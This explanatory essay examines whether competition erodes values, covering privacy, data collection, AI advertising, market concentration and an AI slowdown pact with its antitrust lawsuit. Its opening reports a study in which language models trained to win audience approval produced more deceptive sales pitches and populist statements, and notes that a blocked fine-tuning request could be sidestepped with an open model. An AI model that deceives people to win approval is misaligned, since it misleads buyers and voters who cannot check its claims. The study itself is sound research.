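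Deception and success did not always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but sold hardly any better, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and other demographics, the trained models again won more often. Misleading sales pitches increased by 18% on average and populism by 19%. But false claims in the campaign statements did not increase on average, and three of the four social media results showed less disinformation than before training.

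El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This is close to the result with simulated customers, so the model had learned something about persuading humans. This result doesn't show whether people preferred the misleading pitches. The participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and they never received a product.

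The simulated customers could not catch a lie. They saw the pitches without the original product description, and they couldn't buy the watch case, find that it wasn't silicone, and then return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications. Their experiment is good evidence about markets where buyers cannot check what they are told, but much weaker evidence about markets with returns, reviews and repeat customers.

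El and Zou's study also isolates the effect of training for approval better than the effect of rivalry, because it compared a trained model with an untrained one. A monopolist that wanted to sell more watch cases could train its model the same way, and would presumably get some of the same deception. To measure what competition adds, we would have to compare a seller with rivals to one without.

When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini for the election task through OpenAI's own service, OpenAI's safeguards blocked them. They found no comparable restriction on sales or social media. A supplier's rule like this applies to every rival campaign that uses that supplier, but a campaign can avoid it by downloading an open model, as El and Zou did.

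### Rival advisers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about someone who consults several AIs, none of which fully shares her goals. One of its examples is a doctor whose AI advisers come from drug companies.

Suppose that drug A would do a patient 6 units of good and drug B would do 8. The doctor consults one AI from each manufacturer. Each AI's payoff rises with the patient's benefit, but it also rises by 3 if the doctor prescribes its own company's drug and falls by 3 if she prescribes the other.

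| Drug | Value to the doctor | Value to A's AI | Value to B's AI | Average of the two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 11 | 8 |

A's AI would like her to prescribe the worse drug. But the two biases cancel out, so the average of the AIs' values equals the doctor's. This meets Collina and colleagues' condition that some weighted average of the AIs' goals must match the user's goals, give or take a constant. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the *convex hull*. With two AIs it is like the line between two points, and with three it is like a triangle. Each new AI with a different bias can make the set larger, and so more likely to include what the user wants.

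Suppose the doctor is about to prescribe A because neither AI has told her enough. If either AI told her everything it knew, she would switch to B, and her result would improve from 6 to 8. Since her result is the average of the two AIs' results, at least one of them must gain from the switch. Here the result for B's AI rises from 3 to 11, so it has a reason to tell her what it knows. If A were the better drug, A's AI would have that reason instead.

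Collina and colleagues prove this in general. If a perfectly aligned adviser could tell the user enough to find her best choice, she does just as well in every Nash equilibrium among misaligned advisers. If the average of the AIs' goals differs from hers by at most ε, she loses at most 2ε. They also prove a version in which she tries out every AI and then uses only the best, which is closer to how people choose a product.

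The condition may be realistic. Collina and colleagues found that, across a wide range of public opinion survey questions, a mixture of language models' opinions could match a person's more closely than any single model's did. This is evidence that models differ in useful ways, but not that the companies behind them would compete as the theorem assumes.

The guarantee fails when the AIs share a bias. Suppose the best treatment is no drug, which would do the patient 9 units of good, but each AI loses 5 if the doctor prescribes nothing, so that choice is worth 4 to both. If she is about to prescribe B, telling her that no drug is best would lower the payoff for A's AI from 5 to 4 and for B's AI from 11 to 4, so neither has a reason to tell her. No weighted average of their goals matches hers, and adding a third drug company with the same bias would not help. Something similar could happen with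 chatbots if every company earned more the longer people talked to its chatbot.

The proof also assumes that all the AIs have the same information. If only A's manufacturer knows that drug A damages the liver, B's AI has an incentive to tell the doctor but can't. The guarantee covers only manufacturers that act separately, so it doesn't apply if the two agree to keep quiet about each other's side effects.

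The doctor is much better placed than El and Zou's simulated customers because she knows how each AI behaves, can work out what its answers imply, and can hear from a rival AI that has a reason to correct it. A shopper might get similar help if a competing seller pointed out that the watch case wasn't silicone. But the theorem protects only the person asking for advice. If a campaign manager asks five AIs for the leaflet that will win the most votes, competition may produce a very effective leaflet, but the theorem doesn't protect the voters who believe it, because they didn't ask for the advice.

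## Privacy: whether rivalry or monopoly wears it down

Dafoe listed privacy among the values that global economic competition may be eroding. But a company without rivals can also collect personal data, and may find it easier because its users have nowhere else to go, so monopoly may erode privacy too.

### How personal data becomes performance

Suppose a running app is free and earns its money from advertising, and a shoe company makes £20 on each pair it sells. If one in 1,000 users who see the company's advert buys a pair, each viewing is worth up to 2p to the company. If the app can pick out users training for a marathon, and one in 100 of them buys a pair, each viewing is worth up to 20p. The app can spend the extra revenue on better maps, which attract more runners, whose data make the targeting more accurate.

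Facebook did this on a huge scale. Advertising brought in more than 98% of its revenue in 2017, and *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (Srinivasan, 2019) reports that its advert prices depended directly on data from tracking people.

AI companies can also use personal data to improve the product itself. A developer trains its next model on users' conversations, the better model attracts more users, and they provide more conversations to train on. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) links this to a race for better models and market share. Developers say they have already taken as much English text from the web as they can, so their own customers' conversations are an obvious source of more.

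Either cycle slows once extra data stops improving the adverts or the model. A monopolist would also rather earn 20p than 2p, so the value of data doesn't show that competition causes companies to collect it. Some runners may be glad to see the shoe adverts, in which case they have traded some privacy for something they want, like the patient who shares her medical records in the hope of a cure.

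### When one person's data reveals another's

Companies usually ask each user to agree to data collection. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) explains why this consent can be a weak protection. When one person shares her data, she also reveals facts about people who resemble her, which is an externality.

Their simplest example has two users, here called Ann and Ben. A platform would pay up to 1 for full information about either. Ann values her privacy at 0.5 and Ben values his at 2. If their data were unrelated, Ann would sell and Ben would refuse, and both decisions would make sense.

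Now suppose their tastes are closely related, with a correlation, ρ, of 0.9. Ann's data then removes ρ², or 81%, of the platform's uncertainty about Ben. If Ann sells, Ben has only the remaining 19% to protect, so he will accept 2 × 0.19, or 0.38. If Ann expects Ben to sell, her price falls too, from 0.5 to 0.095. In general, someone who values privacy at v will accept v(1 − ρ²) when the other person sells, and this approaches zero as the correlation approaches 1.

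The platform pays a total of 0.475 for information worth 2 to it, while Ann and Ben lose privacy that they value at 2.5. Together the three are 0.5 worse off than if nobody had sold, although everyone agreed to the deal. If Ben refused to sell, he would still lose privacy he values at 1.62 because of Ann's sale, and he would get nothing in return.

Ben gives up his data for 0.38, even though he values his privacy at more than five times as much. What people do can therefore be a poor guide to how much they value privacy. In surveys, people often say they value it, yet few take much trouble to protect it, and some economists conclude that they don't value it highly after all. That may be true of some people. If Ben had valued his privacy at less than 1, the sale would have made the group better off, and the only problem would have been how little he and Ann got for it.

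A second platform would not solve Ben's problem, because it could compete for Ann's data without paying Ben for what her data reveals about him. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't correct the low prices and can make people worse off. A tax on each sale that matched the harm to others would work in theory, but nobody could calculate it for each person in practice. They propose an intermediary that would remove the part of Ann's data that is informative about Ben before passing it on. Making the data anonymous would instead hide who Ann is but could still reveal a lot about Ben.

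Chatbots create the same problem more directly. Someone who asks one how to help a depressed friend may disclose the friend's illness, and the friend gets no chance to choose a privacy setting.

### Facebook with and without rivals

Srinivasan, a former advertising executive, blames the loss of privacy on the loss of competition. In 2007 there were hundreds of social networks, including MySpace and services from Google and Yahoo. Facebook won users partly by promising more privacy than its rivals, and it promised not to track what people did elsewhere online. It tried to break that promise in 2007 and 2010 but backed down both times. Srinivasan argues that it backed down because users could switch to other networks.

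In 2014 Facebook began using people's activity on other websites to target adverts, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Grew Too Big to Care About Privacy*. By then it had sold shares to the public, gained more than a billion users and outlasted its main competitors. Srinivasan argues that a monopolist that charged for its service would have raised the price, but Facebook was free, so it used its monopoly to take more data instead.

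The timing suggests that the threat of users leaving had held Facebook back. But Facebook first tried to track people when it had plenty of rivals, so it wanted the data before it had a monopoly. It also kept competing with Google for advertisers after it had little competition for users. And this is the history of only one company, at a time when smartphones and online advertising were changing quickly, which could also have made tracking easier or more profitable.

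Srinivasan also accuses Facebook of misleading users about tracking. If that is right, competition gave Facebook a reason to promise privacy, but not to keep the promise after its rivals had gone.

Newspapers and magazines compete with Facebook for advertising, yet thousands of them let it track their own readers through buttons and other tools on their websites. Srinivasan sees this as a sign of Facebook's power. It may also be value erosion, if each publisher feared that by refusing it would lose traffic or advertising to the others.

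### What happened to apps when competition changed

A study of many companies can separate these explanations better than the history of one. For *Competition and Privacy in Online Markets*, Kesler, Kummer and Schulte (2020) collected data on about 1.5 million apps in Google's app store every quarter from October 2015 to January 2018. They used Google's lists of similar apps to sort the apps into several thousand small markets. They counted how many of 25 privacy-sensitive permissions, such as access to the user's location or contacts, each app requested.

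The average app requested 1.33 of them. Apps requested more if they had a large share of their market or if a few apps dominated it. This was true of free apps but not of paid ones, which suggests that users of free apps were giving up data instead of money.

But an app might have become dominant because it collected more data. To check this, Kesler and colleagues looked at what happened after Google announced eight new categories in July 2016. The new categories probably made competing apps easier to find, and the apps that Google moved into them then requested fewer permissions.

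Wang (2026), in *Competition and Privacy*, studied the opposite change, a sudden loss of competition in China. Many people there used virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a phone's internet traffic through another country, to reach foreign apps that the government had blocked. In January 2017 the government restricted VPNs, so Chinese chat and news apps lost foreign competitors. Chinese banking and weather apps already had few foreign competitors.

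Wang analysed more than 300,000 old versions of apps. To estimate what would have happened without the restrictions, Wang compared the affected apps with apps in unaffected categories, giving more weight to those whose requests had followed a similar path before 2017.

| Chinese apps after the VPN restrictions | Change in permissions requested, relative to similar unaffected apps |
|---|---|
| All apps in affected categories | +3.1% |
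| Categories where none of the blocked apps had been popular | no clear change |
| Categories where at least two blocked apps had been popular | +5.4% |
| National and global news apps, sensitive permissions only | +7.6% |
| Regional news apps, sensitive permissions only | no clear change |

The news apps help test whether tighter government control caused the increase in requests for sensitive permissions, because the same censors oversaw all of them. If it had, regional apps should have shown the increase too, but it was clear only in apps that competed with blocked papers such as the *New York Times*.

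But losing rivals explains only a small part of the growth in data collection. The average app went from about 27 permissions to 33 in the unaffected categories and from 30 to 38 in the affected ones, where Wang estimates that the loss of competition added only 1.3. Some of the other new permissions may reflect new features, since the average number of screens in an app grew by more than half in both groups.

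Not all the evidence favours competition. Wang cites Kummer and Schulte's finding that larger firms collect less sensitive data than smaller ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the app studies, because a big firm can face strong rivals and a small one can dominate a tiny market. But it is a reason not to assume that breaking up a large company would make its successors more careful.

Much of this makes sense if we separate competition for users from competition for advertisers. A free app competes for both. Advertisers reward it for collecting more data, while users may leave over it, but only if they notice and have a better alternative.

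Wang found a similar pattern in Android apps. Android asked users to approve only 41 of the 754 permissions that were common enough for Wang to classify, and granted the rest without a prompt during use. In markets where Chinese apps already differed a lot in how private they were, the loss of foreign rivals led to no clear increase in the permissions that users had to approve. In markets where the apps were more alike, these requests rose by about 2%. The other, less visible permissions rose by about 3% in both kinds of market. Companies seem to have held back mainly where users could see the requests and switch to another app.

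### Training AI on conversations

Until August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, trained its models on users' conversations only if they opted in. That month it switched to a policy that allowed training unless users opted out, as Wheeler (2025) recorded in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. For users who allowed training, Anthropic also began keeping the data for five years instead of 30 days. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October to choose.

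Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) explained the change as a way to build more capable models and better detect scams and abuse. It did not mention rivals, but King and colleagues found that the other five large US developers they studied (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) already appeared to train on users' chats by default. Anthropic was competing with them on skills such as coding, which it said the data would improve, so competition was probably part of the cause. But a developer without rivals would also want a better model, and we can't tell from the order of events whether Anthropic would have kept its old rule without competition.

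King and colleagues read 28 policies and related documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025. Four of the six companies appeared to include children's chats in their training data. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training. Google kept chats for 18 months by default, but for three years if a human reviewer had looked at them. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks from language models, adds that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, also trained on users' data by default, and that nobody could reverse the training.

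Business customers got much better terms. The developers generally didn't train on their data unless the customers opted in, and Anthropic's new policy did not apply to them. They were buying from the same companies during the same race, so the intensity of the race can't by itself explain how developers treat consumers. A bank, for example, can have its lawyers read the contract and can take a large account elsewhere, so it comes much closer than a consumer to meeting the conditions under which buyers can protect a value.

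Consumers occasionally manage it too. OpenAI once let search engines list conversations that users had shared, but removed the feature after a public outcry. Outsiders could easily see those chats in search results, but they can't easily see what happens to a chat during training. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that companies were using data for training more widely. They had also become more open about it, but under pressure from regulators.

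### Advertising in ChatGPT

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in the United States on the free version of ChatGPT and on Go, a new $8-a-month plan. It said it wanted to let more people use its tools with fewer limits or without paying (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*). By October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

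A conversation with a chatbot can reveal what someone wants in much more detail than a few search keywords can. In *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, Osmundson (2026) describes how a language model infers the user's intentions over several turns of conversation before an auction determines which advert appears.

OpenAI promised not to give advertisers access to chats, and they receive only totals such as the number of views and clicks. Campaign Asia's *OpenAI announces plans for ads in ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI would not show adverts to under-18s or next to sensitive topics such as health and politics. OpenAI itself can still use a person's conversations to choose which adverts to show them.

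OpenAI's rules on using past conversations to choose adverts have become stricter in at least one way. At the US launch in February, OpenAI chose adverts using the current topic, past chats and earlier responses to adverts, according to the terms quoted in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026). At the end of August, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a narrower default that used the current topic, the user's rough location and the type of device. OpenAI would draw on other activity only if the user opted in. OpenAI opened its advertising system to buyers in Europe and several other regions on the same day, so European privacy law may have influenced the change.

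Competition probably contributed indirectly to OpenAI's decision to sell adverts. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* describes advertising as a way to help cover the company's AI costs, and competing to build better models raises those costs. But adverts also pay for a free service that many people want, and Facebook relied on them long after its main rivals had gone. So OpenAI might well have introduced them even without competition.

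In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the adverts had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. People may not mind the adverts, or may not think much about how OpenAI chooses them. OpenAI has since expanded its plans and wants to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, which could make it harder to tell advice from selling.

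### The cost of privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, covers companies anywhere in the world that target people in the EU and handle their data, so European companies and their foreign rivals are bound by the same rules. But following the rules costs money, and a small developer has fewer customers to spread the cost over.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2023), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared because of the GDPR, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Wang also cites two studies in which the GDPR increased the market share of the largest suppliers of website technology.

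These losses matter for privacy as well as for choice. If the law leaves fewer apps in a market, the survivors may have less reason to be careful with data, as the Chinese apps did after 2017. But *How Data Privacy Regulations Affect Competition* points out that privacy law can also weaken an established company whose advantage comes from the data it has already collected. Losing an app isn't always bad either, since some may have made money only from data collection that the law restricts.

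Europe also competes with countries that have looser rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package, arguing that simpler rules would help European companies compete. One change would confirm that companies can train AI on personal data on the ground of "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent. Weakening people's control over their data because foreign rivals train more freely would be a much clearer case of value erosion than cutting duplicate paperwork, which need not sacrifice any privacy. A government would then be giving up privacy on behalf of its citizens.

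### Government surveillance

The reader who criticised Dafoe's use of privacy as an example thought governments had done much of the damage and face little direct competition. Governments have certainly done a lot. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked slides about a programme called PRISM. According to the slides, Facebook was giving the agency copies of users' communications.

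But governments do compete with each other over security, and this can explain some of their spying. A country that stopped intercepting foreign messages while its rivals continued would know less about their plans than they knew about its own. Like the two messaging companies, rival countries might gain from a pact, but theirs would be especially hard to keep because spies try to prevent anyone from checking what they do.

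Rivalry between countries explains domestic surveillance less well. In 2003, China began its Golden Shield Project, which includes the system that blocks foreign websites. Its official purposes, as quoted by Wang, were to make the police more efficient, help them investigate crime and support public security. A government with no foreign enemies would still have those aims, and might also want to watch its critics. Dafoe himself warns that constant surveillance could make totalitarian governments more secure, and a ruler who fears an uprising would want that security even in a peaceful world.

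AI may increase surveillance simply by making it cheaper, even if rivalry doesn't change. Dafoe gives the example of turning video of a public square into a record of who was there, when, and what they were doing. A police force that could never afford enough people to watch the video may now be able to search it.

Governments and markets are also hard to separate, because a government can use what companies have collected. The police may want a chat that a company kept only to improve its next model. In May 2025 a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, even ones that users had deleted. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) examines the policies some AI companies have for passing conversations to the authorities on their own initiative.

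Governments can also make commercial data collection worse without meaning to. China restricted VPNs to control which websites and apps people could reach. This removed some of the foreign competition that had restrained Chinese apps, and those apps collected more of their users' data.

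## Market competition: how a race can end with fewer rivals

Chinese apps collected more data after their government shut out foreign competitors. Competition can also remove competitors without censorship, and so erode competitive markets, another item on Dafoe's list. Some firms drop out because they can no longer afford to keep up. In other cases, a government spares or favours a large company, hoping it will beat foreign ones.

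### When staying in costs too much

Suppose companies selling similar AI models share £12 billion a year equally, before training costs. The market can support 12 companies if each must spend £1 billion a year to train a competitive model, but only four if each must spend £3 billion.

A growing market doesn't necessarily make room for more companies. If the market doubles from £12 billion to £24 billion but training now costs each company £8 billion, only three can stay. The economist John Sutton explained why costs can rise this way in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). In a larger market, a better product wins more customers, so companies spend more on quality, and those that can't match them have to leave.

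AI has some of these features. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had been growing about 2.4 times a year since 2016. That same year, three start-ups that had trained their own large models licensed their technology to bigger companies, which also hired their founders. Inflection made its deal with Microsoft, Adept with Amazon and Character.AI with Google. Adept said its original plan would have required a lot of effort to raise money.

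This is selection rather than sacrifice, because nobody has to decide to give up competition. Customers may not lose much, since 12 companies training almost identical models spend much more than it takes to produce one good model. The loss becomes serious when so few sellers remain that they can raise prices or neglect what customers want.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how governments could make this much worse. Under pressure from foreign rivals and in need of economic growth, they give AI companies separate, looser laws. This helps the companies buy others and absorb much of the rest of the economy, including energy and logistics. Governments then bring them into the security state because their technology is so sensitive. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic. It also depends on how hard it is to catch up with the leading models,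 because the AI companies would have much less power if imitation were easy.

### Zuckerberg's notes

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before two Senate committees about the company's handling of personal data. He left his notes open on the table, and an Associated Press photographer took a picture of them. In case a senator asked about breaking up Facebook, the notes included the reply that American technology companies were a key asset for the country and that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies.

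Like the airline merger, this gives up competition at home to gain strength abroad. A large company that a government favours or spares for this reason is called a *national champion*. AI companies are natural candidates because, as Dafoe notes, countries compete over general-purpose technologies that are essential to their military and industrial power.

Zuckerberg had an obvious interest in the argument, but it could still be true. It holds only if breaking up the company, or letting it face more rivals, would weaken the country's industry, and if that weakness would matter to the public as well as to shareholders. If Facebook lost advertising to a Chinese app, for example, Facebook would be poorer, but Americans might prefer the app.

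### Google and Meta in court

American judges have since had several chances to break up large technology companies and have declined each time. AI and a Chinese company contributed to these decisions, though not in the way Zuckerberg described in his notes.

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its web browser, Chrome, but he refused in a September 2025 *Memorandum Opinion* from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He banned exclusive deals to distribute Google's search engine but let Google keep paying other companies to carry it, according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*.

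Mehta wrote that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," referring to generative AI such as chatbots. No witness at the first trial had called chatbots a near-term threat to search engines, but the Washington Examiner's *Judge's Google antitrust ruling singes but doesn't burn search giant* reports that the first witness at the remedies hearing focused on them. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) explains that Mehta accepted that chatbots were not close to replacing Google's search engine, but thought they might eventually do so and that the court should let the market work.

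Mehta spared Google a break-up partly because he thought new rivals might weaken its monopoly without one, which is nearly the opposite of the argument for a national champion. The risk is that Google also comes to dominate chatbots, so that the new competition is Google itself. Mehta tried to guard against this by extending the ban on exclusive deals to Gemini, Google's chatbot. NetChoice, an industry group, did welcome the ruling in Zuckerberg's terms, praising it for not "dismantling a leading American tech company at a pivotal time in history".

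The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. He found that the FTC had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly, because people now spent much of their time watching similar videos on YouTube and TikTok. When TikTok briefly went offline in the United States in January 2025, many of its users turned to Facebook and Instagram. TikTok's Chinese parent company thus helped Meta avoid a break-up by competing for its American users.

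A third case concerned the software Google uses to sell advertising space on other companies' websites. The Justice Department and 17 states asked Judge Leonie Brinkema to make Google sell its advertising exchange and the tool publishers use to offer space on it. In September 2026 she ordered changes to how the business operates but rejected a sale, which she called "neither realistic nor needed", as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Montoya (2026) argues in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that the two Google rulings together change very little about its monopolies.

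European officials took a harder line on the same conduct. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, reports the European Commission's view that only selling part of the business would solve the problem. The US government itself asked for these break-ups, under presidents of both parties, and none of the judges' main reasons was that America needed large companies to compete with China, so the contrast doesn't show that America protects its champions and Europe doesn't.

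### Does a champion perform better?

The case for a champion is strongest if larger companies with fewer rivals innovate more. Economists have argued for decades about whether they do. The best-known evidence comes from *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship*, a 2005 paper by Philippe Aghion and four co-authors. It compared competition with patents in British industries from 1973 to 1994, giving more weight to patents that later inventors cited often. Innovation rose with competition up to a point, then fell as competition increased further.

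The explanation depends on how close the rivals are. Suppose two companies have equally good technology, and each earns 5 when competition is gentle but only 1 when it is fierce. If either could earn 10 by innovating and getting ahead, its profit would rise by 5 under gentle competition and by 9 under fierce competition. Fierce competition therefore gives both companies a stronger reason to innovate.

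A company that has fallen behind and earns nothing would gain 5 by catching up under gentle competition but only 1 under fierce competition, so fierce competition may lead it to give up. Level rivals, however, work harder to get ahead when competition is fierce. As a result, more industries end up with one leader and one discouraged laggard, which is why innovation eventually falls.

Later studies have not found the same curve everywhere. In 2013, Aamir Hashmi found that more competition went with slightly less innovation among American manufacturers, and suggested that the British result differed because British rivals had been closer to each other in technology. A year later, Juan Correa and Carmine Ornaghi, also using American data, found that more competition went with more innovation. The results may differ partly because competition is hard to measure from profits, and a successful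 invention can itself increase profits.

The hard disk drive industry is a useful comparison for AI because it shrank from about a dozen global companies to three in 20 years. Mitsuru Igami and Kosuke Uetake estimated in 2020 that the first few rivals greatly affected a company's incentive to innovate, while additional ones had little effect. They concluded that blocking mergers when three or fewer companies are left strikes about the right balance. If AI is similar, a country gains little from having ten leading developers instead of five, but it could lose a lot by going from three to one.

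Government-backed champions have a mixed record. Airbus, which European governments created and supported, became a serious competitor to Boeing. The British government encouraged the merger that created the carmaker British Leyland in 1968, and had to rescue the company in 1975. Two examples can't settle much, but these two affected competition differently. Airbus gave airlines around the world another supplier, while British Leyland combined companies that had been competing with each other.

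Broader evidence also supports competition at home. In *Competing at Home to Win Abroad* (2001), Mariko Sakakibara and Michael Porter found that, across a wide range of Japanese industries, those with stronger domestic rivalry had larger shares of world exports. Aghion and different co-authors found in 2015 that Chinese industrial policy raised productivity more when it supported competitive industries or spread aid among more firms. A government that wants its AI industry to be strong abroad may therefore do better to support several companies than to choose one.

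Officials have also tested claims about foreign threats before accepting them. In 2019 the French and German governments supported a merger between the train makers Alstom and Siemens, partly so that the new company could compete with China's state-owned giant, CRRC. The European Commission blocked the merger because it found that Chinese companies were unlikely to enter the European markets in question soon, and that the merger would immediately leave European railways with less choice.

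There could still be a real trade-off in AI. If a single training run becomes so expensive that only one company in a country can pay for it, splitting that company in two could leave neither able to compete. But this argument is only about the size of one project, and the two companies could also solve the problem by sharing a data centre. It is a weak argument for letting an AI company also own an advertising exchange.

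### How concentrated is AI?

Economists often measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. A market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its score is above 1,800.

The figures below are from around 2025. The scores count only the companies named, so the full scores would be a little higher.

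| What the companies sell | Largest companies' shares | Score from these companies alone |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips for data centres | Nvidia 92% | 8,464 |
| Chipmaking for other companies | TSMC 65% | 4,225 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon 30%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | 1,469 |

Chips are by far the most concentrated of the three. Nvidia's share somewhat overstates its power because the figure excludes different types of AI chips designed by other companies, such as Google. But many of these companies, like Nvidia, need TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make their chips.

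The market for AI models looks more competitive. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of roughly similar ability, and several other companies are not far behind. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are mostly Chinese and trail the leaders by some months. A customer who thinks a leading chatbot costs too much can often use one of these instead. This limits prices even if few companies can afford to build the most advanced model.

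However, the companies are less independent than a list of models suggests. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. All three also sell computing power to the developers they invested in, so they can profit whichever model wins. A new developer usually has to rent computers from a company that already has its own model or a stake in someone else's.

The race has not yet produced a monopoly in AI models, and it has probably encouraged open-weight developers to enter the market. The danger of monopoly is greater in chips and computing. But value erosion does not explain all of the concentration there, because Nvidia built much of its lead on software that programmers had used for years, and chip factories are extremely expensive with or without a race.

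### When a pact looks like a cartel

The two messaging companies would both have gained from agreeing to protect privacy. But companies that fix prices also gain from agreeing to limit competition, and competition law exists largely to stop them.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, by examining each agreement's actual effects on competition. A pact to make AI safer by developing it more slowly fits this test poorly, because much of its benefit goes to people outside the market.

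The US Supreme Court considered a very similar argument in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to poor and dangerous work. This argument describes value erosion without using the term, and the court rejected it as a defence. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The society could still ask for a safety law, but it could not excuse its ban by arguing that competition was dangerous.

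Competition law is now an issue for the leading AI companies. In July 2026, senior employees of several of them signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked for government support for a global slowdown of automated AI development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that recent incidents showed how dangerous groups of AI agents could become. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.

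Amodei acknowledged that some of this was legally difficult. He wanted the US government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but thought the companies could begin without an exemption or new legislation. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun working together some weeks earlier.

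### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make these products. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would require, making subscriptions worth less. They want three times their losses in damages and a court order against the agreement.

The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on public statements and press reports rather than leaked documents. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. It cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent.

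This puts a company that wants to slow down in a difficult position. A sensible way to start a pact is to promise to slow down if everyone else does. A Lawfare article quotes a leading AI company promising almost exactly this, provided it could verify what the others were doing. But if rivals publicly accept such a promise, that is also good evidence of an agreement. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but that is how it would lose the most ground to its competitors.

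The lawsuit may still fail. The plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement, and executives can lawfully reach the same opinion about a danger and say so in public. The plaintiffs also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer says that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. Both sides claim to be protecting the public from AI, but disagree about whether to trust the companies to do it together.

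### Whether the companies need an exemption

Many officials suspect the companies' motives. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, doubted that the companies were sincere in asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption they sought from Congress and regulators as broad, unlike Amodei's narrow waiver. The Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

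It is reasonable to suspect that a safety pact between companies is really a cartel. Amodei argues that coordination would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. A company that sincerely feared a disaster would want such a deal, but so would one that only wanted to protect its lead. The terms of the pact can help show which it is. A limit that applies to the leaders and lets smaller rivals catch up is less likely to be an attempt to protect the leaders' profits than one that mainly burdens newcomers.

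The lawyers and economists consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, were also mostly against an exemption. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked them whether the law should give special protection to rivals that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Only one of the published replies was open to an exemption. Most who replied thought existing law was adequate but that guidance from the authorities would help. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Another cited the engineers' case and warned that if safety could justify harm to competition, other political goals might soon do the same.

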